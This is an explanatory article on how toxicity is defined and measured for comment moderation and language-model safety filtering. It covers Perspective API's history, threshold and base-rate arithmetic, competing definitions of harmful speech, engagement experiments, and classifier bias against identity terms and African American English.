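# Defining and measuring toxicity for content moderation and language-model safety filters

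## What a toxicity score is and where it is used

A toxicity score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely people are to find a piece of text abusive. It is produced by a classifier, a statistical model trained on a large collection of texts that people have labelled. Websites use the scores to decide which comments to publish, hide or pass to a moderator. Companies that build large language models use them to filter training text and to check what the models write.

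For most of the past decade, the standard source of toxicity scores has been Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers dispute this definition, but much of the field has used it.

### From Wikipedia's talk pages to Perspective

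*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women harassed online during the Gamergate campaign. The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations and that human moderators cannot read everything.

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a joint project of Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, was an early attempt to measure toxicity. The researchers collected 63 million comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss the encyclopedia, and paid crowd workers to label about 116,000 of them. At least ten raters judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. In a random sample, a majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of comments. This was too few to learn from, so the researchers added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them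 for personal attacks. A majority saw an attack in 16.9% of those.

Their classifier used short sequences of letters, which are more reliable than whole words when people misspell swear words. It was trained on the share of raters who saw an attack (0.7 if seven in ten did) instead of the majority's yes-or-no verdict, and this made it better even at predicting that verdict. By the study's measures, the classifier was as good as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers, and it could score all 63 million comments.

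Perspective, launched in 2017, offered the same kind of judgement to anyone whose application Jigsaw accepted. Nieman Lab listed *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and Wikipedia as the first testers. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, *Times* moderators were reading about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

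A request contains a piece of text and the names of the attributes to score. The main attribute is toxicity; others include insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. The service returns a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute. For some attributes, it can also score separate parts of a long comment, so that a moderator can find the offending sentence. The request format in Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API* has a field for the article or earlier comment that the text replies to. But according to Jigsaw's developer notes, as copied by the moderation tool ModsysML, filling in this field does not change the score.

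Jigsaw rebuilt the models behind the service several times. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one version, a single neural network for many languages, trained on 38 million labelled records. The network works from the raw bytes of a text and has no fixed vocabulary, which helps with emoji, deliberate misspellings and comments that mix two languages.

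The Perspective API shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. Researchers will lose more than the notice suggests. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw did not let users keep an old version of a model, and after the shutdown nobody will be able to recompute published scores at all. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets.

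### One comment in a moderation pipeline

Suppose a reader writes "Did you even open the article, you idiot?" under a news story, and the classifier gives the comment a score of 0.82. The score has no effect until the site's owner chooses a threshold, the score above which the site treats a text as toxic, and decides what happens when a comment exceeds it.

A comment with a toxicity score of 0.82 can be treated differently from site to site, because the outcome depends on each site's rules as well as the score. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents a plugin with a default threshold of 0.8. The plugin warns the commenter and rejects the comment if its score stays above the threshold, but it skips the check if Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds to answer. Jigsaw's developer notes, in the copy from ModsysML, describe a small site that holds comments for its few moderators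 only if they score 0.9 or higher, so it would publish this one at once. The notes also imagine a large publisher whose staff read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure. They would give this comment an ordinary reading.

Besides removing a comment or sending it for review, a site can make it less visible or let readers sort by toxicity. Jigsaw's browser extension Tune, which Rieder and Skop describe, lets readers set the threshold with a dial. Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation records, attaches labels to posts. Each label has a default action, which is to hide the post, put a warning in front of it, or show a badge. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used the delay before a label appeared as a sign of whether a machine or a person had applied it. The median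 delay was 7.1 seconds for pornography, which suggests automated labeling, and 8.4 days for rudeness, which suggests that people applied the labels.

How well these uses work in practice is less clear. In its own publicity, Jigsaw cites a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy in which 40% of users changed their comment after a warning, and a 20% fall in toxic messages on the gaming platform FACEIT. Jigsaw has advised clients not to automate moderation fully because, it says, such models will always make some mistakes.

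### Scores in the making of language models

Perspective's designers intended it for conversations between people. Language-model developers later found other uses for it, as Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on the service, explained in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. She named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used it.

Developers can score text for toxicity before training a model on it and remove any that scores above a threshold, so that the model learns from less abuse. Text that the classifier removes by mistake never reaches the model either.

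Once a model is in service, a classifier can screen users' prompts and the model's answers. The software company Salesforce, for example, scores its models' answers for toxicity by default and returns a flag with the score, according to its *Access Models API with Apex*. Some developers train a separate language model, called a guard model, to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

Researchers also use toxicity scores to evaluate language models. In the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, they give a model the first half of a sentence, chosen to provoke toxic output, and score its continuations with Perspective. The scores measure how prone the model is to producing toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter their training data.

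### Concept, construct and instrument

Social scientists distinguish between a concept, a construct and an instrument, and Hartmann and colleagues apply this distinction to Perspective. The phrase "toxicity score" blurs the three. The concept is the broad, contested notion people start with, here something like "talk that poisons a discussion". The construct is the explicit definition chosen to measure it, such as Jigsaw's. The instrument is the procedure that produces the number. For Perspective, it includes the question raters were asked, the choice of comments they saw, the rule for combining their answers, and the trained model.

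A toxicity score can be wrong because the definition misses part of what people mean by toxicity, in which case even a perfect classifier would measure the wrong thing. It can also be wrong because the measurement doesn't follow a sound definition. Even the wording of the question put to raters can matter. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but the wording that produces the most agreement may not be the one that best captures the concept.

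A score of 0.82 means that an estimated 82% of readers would consider the comment toxic, not that the comment is 82% as bad as a comment can be. Perspective's raters marked whether a comment was toxic, and the training label was the share who said yes. The score is therefore not a good measure of how strongly readers would object. "You idiot" is a mild insult, but it can score high because nearly everyone recognises it as an insult. A veiled threat that only four raters in ten notice would have a label of 0.4, even if it greatly frightens the person who receives it.

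Even the reading "82 in 100 people would call this toxic" overstates what the score means. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Real traffic has a very different mix.

### Counting the errors

To see how large, one needs to know how common bad posts are. The share of all texts that really are toxic, or really break the rules, is the base rate. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 Bluesky posts at random, judged each against the platform's policy, and found that 2.7% broke it. (The policy covers sexual and violent images as well as abuse, and with only 27 such posts the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2% to 4%.)

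Take a million posts at that base rate, and a classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of everything else.

| | Breaks the rules | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24,300 | 48,650 | 72,950 |
| Not flagged | 2,700 | 924,350 | 927,050 |
| Total | 27,000 | 973,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, here 24,300 of 27,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that it flags, here 48,650 of 973,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 24,300 of 72,950, or about 33%. Innocent posts outnumber violations 36 to 1, so about two in three flags are mistakes even though the classifier flags only one innocent post in twenty.

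Precision depends as much on the base rate, the share of posts that break the rules, as on the classifier. A classifier with a precision of about 95% on a test set in which half the posts break the rules would have a precision of about 15% at a base rate of 1%, which is close to what Wulczyn and colleagues found on Wikipedia.

The same arithmetic applies to the score itself. Suppose that on Jigsaw's half-and-half set, a comment scoring 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic, or odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 2.7%, the starting odds are 27 to 973 instead of 1 to 1. If nothing else about the comments differs, the odds for a comment scoring 0.9 become 9 × 27/973, or about 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. The share of flagged posts also doesn't show how much toxicity a site contains. In the example, the classifier flags 7.3% of posts, nearly three times the true prevalence.

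Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, since the classifier then flags only the clearest cases. Researchers often combine the two into a single figure, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.49 in the example. The balance between precision and recall varies considerably across real systems. Singh and colleagues put the precision of Bluesky's own moderation at 0.84 and its recall at 0.22, so its labels were mostly right but it missed more than three-quarters of the harmful posts. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy labels, principles and detailed rules to Google's Gemini 3.5, it reached a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on the random posts.

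Simple accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. The classifier in the example is right about 94.9% of posts, and a program that never flagged anything would be right about 97.3%. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed rate of agreement between two labellers, subtracts the rate that chance alone would produce given how often each says yes, and divides by the most that the difference could have been:

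kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement in the example is 90.4%, so kappa is (0.949 − 0.904) / (1 − 0.904), or about 0.47. Agreement between people needs the same correction. In a small check for *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two labellers looking for personal attacks agreed on 96 comments out of 100, but kappa was only 0.69, which implies they would have agreed on about 87 by chance.

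### What is toxicity a property of?

All of these figures depend on someone correctly judging which posts are toxic. A person had to decide which posts belonged in the table's column for posts that break the rules. When the classifier and that person disagree, we can't tell which is wrong without first defining toxicity. It might be defined by the words themselves, the context in which they appear, the audience that reads them, the harm done in an exchange, or the breach of a written rule.

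These answers differ in some cases. "I am a gay man" insults nobody, but sentences like it scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" contains no slurs or swearing. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile unless the reader knows that it answers a question about a film's title. Two friends may greet each other with a reclaimed slur, which is a slur used without hostility by members of the group it names. Someone may send an insult in a language that the recipient cannot read. A classifier that receives only the text has to give each of these the same score regardless of where it appears or who reads it.

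## How toxicity differs from hate speech, incivility and dangerous content

Toxicity is one of several overlapping terms for harmful speech, along with hate speech, abusive language, offensive language, incivility and profanity. Researchers often use one term when they mean another, partly because none has a single agreed definition. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, point out that the law can protect a remark that a platform's policy forbids, and that one dataset can label it toxic and another non-toxic, without anyone being inconsistent.

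### Neighbouring terms

The table gives a working definition of each term, with an example that separates it from a term close to it.

| Term | What it covers | Example | Neighbouring term that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Swear words, however the speaker uses them | "You look fucking gorgeous" | Toxicity: this is a compliment |
| Offensive language | Anything likely to offend or disgust readers | A crude joke about corpses | Abusive language: the joke attacks nobody |
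| Abusive language | Attacks, threats and insults | "You are worthless and everyone here knows it" | Hate speech: the attack has nothing to do with a group |
| Hate speech | Attacks on people for their race, religion, sexuality or a similar trait | "With respect, people of that faith should not be allowed to vote" | Incivility: the wording is polite |
| Incivility | Breaches of politeness that people consider inappropriate | A debater who keeps interrupting an opponent | Toxicity: few viewers would leave over it |
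| Toxicity (Jigsaw's definition) | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion | A rant about faked moon landings in a thread about a bereavement | Abusive language: the rant attacks nobody |

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) reviewed earlier work and found that definitions of hate speech generally include a target. There is less agreement about the broader terms. They treat toxicity as an umbrella term for hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. Jigsaw instead defines toxicity by its manner (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable) and its effect (people leave).

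The concept of incivility comes from the study of politics. Vargiu, Nai and Garzia, in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, define it as a breach of politeness norms that is also socially inappropriate. Under this definition, bluntness that everyone present thinks justified would not be uncivil.

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, drew two distinctions that apply to all these terms. Abuse may be directed at a particular person or concern a group in general, and it may be explicit or implicit. "You idiot" is directed and explicit. "I know which school your daughter goes to" is directed and implicit when used as a threat. A slur against a whole nationality is general and explicit. "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" is general and implicit, because it concerns a group and the reader has to infer the insult.

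Implicit abuse is harder to detect because recognising it takes knowledge that the text doesn't contain. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese internet users hide aggression behind homophones, irony and cultural allusions, and how the same sentence can carry very different intentions on different platforms.

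### Dangerous content

A text can be dangerous without being abusive in any of these senses. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "Could you please explain how to make a nerve agent at home? Thank you." The request is polite and insults nobody, so it is not toxic by Jigsaw's definition. It is dangerous because of what an answer would enable someone to do. A correct answer in the style of a chemistry textbook would not be toxic either. A request can also be rude but harmless, such as "Explain photosynthesis, you useless heap of junk."

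For this reason, no threshold can turn a toxicity score into a general safety score. A threshold low enough to catch the polite request would also catch most ordinary questions. A language model could have a very low average toxicity score and still answer every request for weapon instructions, or write fraudulent emails in flawless English. Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless found research on the safety of language models that used Perspective's toxicity score as its measure and did not mention the mismatch.

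### When one term stands in for another

Berezin and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison of hate-speech datasets by Fortuna, Soler and Wanner as evidence that researchers have applied the labels "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" to effectively the same data. This makes test results hard to interpret. If a classifier trained to detect toxicity does badly on a hate-speech dataset, it may be a poor classifier, or the raters who labeled the two datasets may have been answering different questions.

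The clearest case is political incivility. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) gives the usual argument for measuring it with a toxicity classifier: people associate incivility with rudeness, and Jigsaw's definition of toxicity mentions rudeness, so a toxicity classifier should be able to pick out uncivil posts. The study used Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw, and counted a post as uncivil if it scored above 0.82. By this measure, 0.8% of American legislators' tweets were uncivil, and 47.1% of Democrats and 32.6% of Republicans had posted at least one.

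Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), in *Incivility or Invalidity?*, compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. A classifier would get that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were correct. If one tweet in five were uncivil, a program that flagged every tweet would also score 0.33.

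*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) had already pointed to a reason. The study collected judgements of civility for a month of three American news programmes. People perceived clear differences between the programmes, but Perspective's scores did not reliably distinguish them. Most of the differences lay between civil and borderline speech, which did not involve slurs or threats, and in that range the scores were mostly noise. Some words raised the score whatever the speaker meant, and mentions of identity groups often had this effect. That is a serious fault in a measure of American political talk, much of which is about such groups. If Detoxify shares it, a party whose legislators talk more about race or sexuality will look less civil than it is.

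*Correlating Self Report and Trace Data* (2020), however, found that people who admitted to being uncivil in online political discussions also tended to write posts that Perspective identified as uncivil. This is compatible with the poor result on tweets because errors on single posts partly cancel out across a person's posts. A score can therefore help to rank people even though it is a bad guide to any one post.

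Human coding of incivility also varies with context. Vargiu and colleagues showed 1,884 Americans attacks by invented political candidates, all containing insults or ridicule. People rated an attack as more uncivil when the candidate's profile described them as aggressive, and when the surrounding campaign was already full of incivility. The researchers had predicted the opposite, on the theory that people notice a breach less when they expect it. A score computed from the text alone can't account for these differences.

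Even the word "toxicity" can refer to two different constructs. Atil and colleagues tested Perspective on texts that their own raters had labelled using the umbrella definition, 47% of them as toxic. Perspective's F1 was 0.59, lower than the 0.64 it would have scored by flagging every text. The test was hard, since some of the texts came from a machine-written collection of implicit hate. But because the raters were not using Jigsaw's definition, the result is weak evidence of how well Perspective measures what Jigsaw meant by toxicity.

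### The premises in Jigsaw's definition

Jigsaw's definition makes several assumptions, each of which can fail separately. One is that toxicity is a property of a single comment. If fifty people each tell a newcomer "nobody asked you", they may well drive the newcomer away, although each message is only mildly rude.

A comment needs to fit only one of the three adjectives. What counts as rude or disrespectful depends on a community's manners, and Berezin and colleagues note that raters disagree even about "I don't like you". "Unreasonable" is different because it can describe a bad argument made in a pleasant tone.

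Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave a discussion. The second condition excludes much rudeness, such as affectionate insults between regulars. The first excludes comments that make people leave for other reasons, such as an announcement that the forum will start charging. However, Jigsaw's raters could mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone, so the training labels reflect a looser definition than the published one.

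Calling a comment "likely to make people leave" is a prediction about its effect, and the labels record raters' guesses, not observations of anyone leaving. The definition also doesn't specify whether "people" means the person under attack, the regular participants or the average reader. "Leave" is vague too, since it could mean closing one thread, reading on but no longer posting, or quitting the site. Some of Jigsaw's raters saw wording that covers the second case by adding "or give up on sharing your perspective".

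### Do toxic comments drive people away?

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the forecast in a field experiment. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, who agreed to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they did. For the next six weeks, it hid every post, comment and reply on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with a toxicity score above 0.3 from a randomly chosen half of them, without notice or gaps on the page. The scores came mainly from Detoxify, whose training labels are based on the "leave a discussion" wording. The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms would have shown, and the average toxicity of what these users saw was 73% lower than in the control group.

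People used the platforms less when the extension hid toxic comments, although they should have used them more if such comments drive readers away. Time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and time on YouTube fell by 7%. Time on Twitter did not clearly change, but users opened the site less often. They also opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social networks, where the extension hid nothing.

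The effect was small. A combined index of engagement fell by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the fall was only marginally significant under a stricter statistical treatment. But the researchers found no clear sign of the increase that Jigsaw's premise implies, apart from a marginally significant rise in reactions and posts on YouTube. They call their estimates conservative because a classifier trained to find comments that make people leave should, if anything, have pushed engagement up.

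The experiment also offers evidence on whether toxicity silences people who stay. Users who were spared toxic content did not post or react noticeably more. They may have done so slightly less on Facebook and slightly more on YouTube. On Twitter, they posted less from their phones, where the extension did not operate. The content they wrote was 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

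Curiosity may explain part of this. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. They didn't necessarily enjoy the posts, since a person may dislike a hostile post and still feel curious about the replies. People rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and a profane post as more entertaining, so the two kinds of toxicity may hold attention for different reasons.

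Two earlier observational studies agree with the experiment, and Hartmann and colleagues cite both against Jigsaw's premise. Rathje and colleagues (2021) found that hostility towards the opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter. Saveski and colleagues (2021) found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger, wider and deeper trees of replies than non-toxic ones. Neither finding is strong evidence alone, because a divisive subject can produce both hostility and replies, and a long conversation has more chances to turn toxic. A deep tree of replies could also come from two people who kept arguing after everyone else had left.

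### Who leaves

A defender of Jigsaw's definition can reply that average engagement may rise while the targets of abuse leave. Suppose 100 people each spend ten minutes a day on a forum, or 1,000 minutes in total. If toxic comments drive away the five people they target but keep the other 95 on the forum for an extra minute each, the total rises to 1,045 minutes.

The 2025 experiment could easily have missed such people, because it recruited active users through Twitter, and anyone whom abuse had already driven off the site was unlikely to see the advertisement. Its participants were also reading a whole feed, most of which had nothing to do with them personally. Use fell more among participants whose feeds had been more toxic than the median before the experiment. The researchers suggest that these people tolerate toxic content better, or even like it, as one would expect if those who can't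 bear it had already left.

A later experiment, partly funded by Jigsaw, better reflects what ordinary readers see. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers hid posts with a Perspective score above 0.33 from some of them. After six weeks, these users' symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher than the control group's, and they were lonelier. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than personal ties. When the researchers could identify the politics of a hidden post, it usually matched the user's own.

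Much of the toxicity in a typical feed comes from the reader's own side and is aimed at somebody else, so it is not surprising that such posts don't drive the reader away. There is much less evidence about how they affect the people they attack. Jigsaw based its premise on the experience of women harassed in the Gamergate campaign. That experience is a reason to take the premise seriously, but it doesn't show how often targets leave or how much abuse it takes to make them leave. Researchers could test this directly by following people after they receive abuse and comparing them with similar people who received none.

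The premise therefore looks false as a claim about readers in general, but it remains plausible as a claim about targets. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the definition treats a reaction that varies from reader to reader as a property of the text.

### Five test cases

Five cases are useful for comparing definitions of toxicity, because each is hard for a different reason.

"I am a gay man" is not hate speech, abuse or profanity, and few people would call it rude. But abusive comments often mention gay people, so a classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. The sentence also shows why Jigsaw's definition of toxicity needs both of its conditions. It might well make some readers leave a forum hostile to gay people, and the definition excludes it only because it isn't rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

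"I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" presents a prejudice as a matter of taste. Readers have to infer the insult, which is that black doctors are worse or less welcome than others. Someone who judges by tone might let the comment pass, but someone who asks whether it disparages people for their race would not. It is most likely to drive away black readers, and if they are a small part of the audience, an average over all readers will understate the effect.

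"Keep the hell out" may be an angry order or the answer to "What was that film called?" Even a better classifier could not distinguish the two from those words alone. It would need the earlier comment, and someone would have to decide how much of a conversation to give a classifier or a rater.

Even the whole conversation may not be enough to judge a reclaimed slur between friends, because the meaning depends on who the speakers are and how they know each other. Berezin and colleagues note that the same slur can be an insult from an outsider, a sign of solidarity within the group, or a quotation in an appeal against a moderator's decision. Platforms often don't know their users' ethnicity or sexuality, and collecting this information to improve moderation would create a privacy risk. A stranger who reads the exchange may also take offence when neither friend does.

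Berezin and colleagues define toxicity by the stress that a perceived breach of norms causes in an audience, so a message meant to offend can still be low in toxicity. In their example, someone sends a profane message in Chinese to a person who knows no Chinese. The words are abusive, but Berezin and colleagues would rate the exchange as low in toxicity because the recipient feels nothing. That could change if the recipient presses a "translate" button the next day. A moderator enforcing a written ban on insults would remove the message whether or not the recipient understood it.

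## Toxicity as a property of the text

The simplest view is that toxicity depends only on the text. Berezin and colleagues write this as y = f(x), where x is a piece of text, y is its toxicity label or score, and f is the rule that assigns y to x. On this view, two identical texts are always equally toxic, whoever wrote or reads them and whatever came before them. The view is false if two uses of the same sentence can differ in toxicity.

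Perspective works this way, although Jigsaw's definition mentions people's reactions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. People can use such a classifier without believing that toxicity lies in the words, since they may regard the text as the best evidence they have.

### The case for judging text alone

Raters judge most comments the same way whether or not they see the surrounding conversation. For example, "You are worthless and everyone here knows it" is an insult in almost any setting, and "Thanks, that fixed it" is rarely one. A site may reasonably decide that too few comments depend on context to justify collecting it.

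The text is also often the only information available. A company filtering billions of web pages usually doesn't know who wrote a sentence or for whom. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, but they acknowledge that this would reduce privacy.

Judging text alone is also consistent and easy to audit. The same sentence gets the same result whoever posts it. An outsider can change one word in a sentence and attribute any change in the score to that word. Researchers found many of the faults in text-only classifiers this way.

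A rule that treats every use of a word alike is consistent, but if one group uses the word harmlessly far more often than others do, the rule will mostly penalise that group.

### How a text-only classifier works

The crudest method is to flag any comment that contains a word from a list. This method flags "You look fucking gorgeous" but passes "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".

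A better method learns a weight for each word, or for each short sequence of letters, from comments that people have labelled. To score a new comment, the program adds the weights of the words in it to a starting value and converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the starting value is −3 and "idiot" has a weight of 4. A comment with no weighted words scores 0.05, and one containing "idiot" scores 0.73. Adding up weights works well for plain insults, but it ignores word order, so "I hate him, not you" and "I hate you, not him" get the same score.

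Most recent classifiers are transformers, neural networks that can use word order and context. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned general patterns of language, often by predicting missing words in a large body of text. The model splits a comment into words and parts of words and represents each as a list of numbers. Each layer adjusts every list using the others, so the numbers for "hate" can reflect a "don't" earlier in the sentence. A final step combines the results into a single number, z, and converts it into a score with the formula above.

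Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled comments. If p is the share of raters who objected to a comment and y is the model's score, a common measure of error is:

error = −p ln(y) − (1 − p) ln(1 − y)

If seven in ten raters objected to a comment, the error is smallest when y is 0.7. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error, so its scores come to predict the share of raters who would object. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) fine-tuned a transformer called DeBERTa and used it in a study of 89.6 million tweets. Their model outperformed Perspective on a standard set of labelled comments.

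This procedure trains the model without the raters' reasons for objecting. Any pattern that helps predict their labels reduces the error, whether it is an insult or a word that often appears near insults. The model is unlikely to learn to separate the two unless the training data contain enough harmless uses of the word.

### Identity terms

The best-known tests of text-only classifiers date from 2017 to 2021. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since then, so the figures describe old models.

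In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) explained why Jigsaw's early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". The training data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). Labelling a comment toxic because it contained "gay" would therefore have been correct more often than not. For "black", which appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, the same calculation gives 11%.

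To correct the imbalance, the Jigsaw team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a…" and "I hate all…". For each term, they measured the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell by 29%, and the classifier did about as well as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages instead did not help.

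### African American English

A classifier can also penalise the way a group writes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compares Perspective's toxicity scores for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", a neutral phrase in African American English, scored 95%.

They also trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets, the Davidson and Founta datasets, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The classifier trained on the Davidson data wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. With the Founta data, the equivalent figures for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy did not show this disparity, since the Davidson classifier was right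 about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others.

These error rates treat the raters' labels as correct. If raters had marked harmless tweets as offensive, the true false positive rate would be even higher. Sap and colleagues therefore asked new raters to judge 1,351 tweets. Raters who knew nothing about the author judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when raters were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

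In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found evidence of systematic racial bias in all five, so the problem was not limited to one team's labels.

The experiment by Sap and colleagues does not quite establish their conclusion that "text alone does not determine offensiveness". They told raters the dialect of a tweet, but they had worked out the dialect from the tweet's words, so that information was already in the text. The raters had overlooked it or didn't know what it meant. A text-only classifier trained on labels from better-informed raters could learn that "his ass" often just means "him".

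### HateCheck

A single accuracy figure doesn't show what a classifier gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents 29 tests for hate-speech classifiers, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people who worked on online hate at charities and campaign groups. The tests contain 3,728 short texts, which are hateful in 18 of the tests. In the other 11, they are harmless but resemble hateful texts, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

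The researchers tested Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. They also tested two versions of BERT, an earlier transformer, with the same design, one trained on the Davidson data and the other on the Founta data. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier judged correctly in nine of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
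|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising a group ("[group] are scum") | Hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 |
| Implicit insult ("[group] belong in a zoo") | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
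| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Neutral mention ("I live with two [group]") | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Praise ("[group] are great") | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |

Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful texts correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 76.6%, not far above the 68.8% from labelling every text hateful. All three classifiers could distinguish harmless swearing from hateful swearing, so they did more than match words to a list. They were much worse at classifying texts in which a "no" or a pair of quotation marks reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase.

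The two BERT models differed greatly on some tests, and only their training data can explain this. The one trained on the Davidson data classified 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of the n-word as not hateful, and the other classified all of them as hateful. This is probably because the Davidson dataset has a separate label for language that is offensive but not hateful, which Röttger and colleagues counted as "not hateful". The same dataset had produced the 46.3% error rate on African American English when the task was to identify offensive tweets.

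HateCheck shows the faults of particular classifiers, but it can't show that toxicity depends on more than the text. Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out cases that needed context. They had five raters judge each text alone and discarded any text that fewer than four labelled as intended. A good enough text-only classifier could therefore pass every test.

### Friendly insults

People also use insults to show affection. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) built on research into "mock impoliteness", banter that helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. They used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and found that a significant number of their accounts scored higher for toxicity than white nationalists' accounts.

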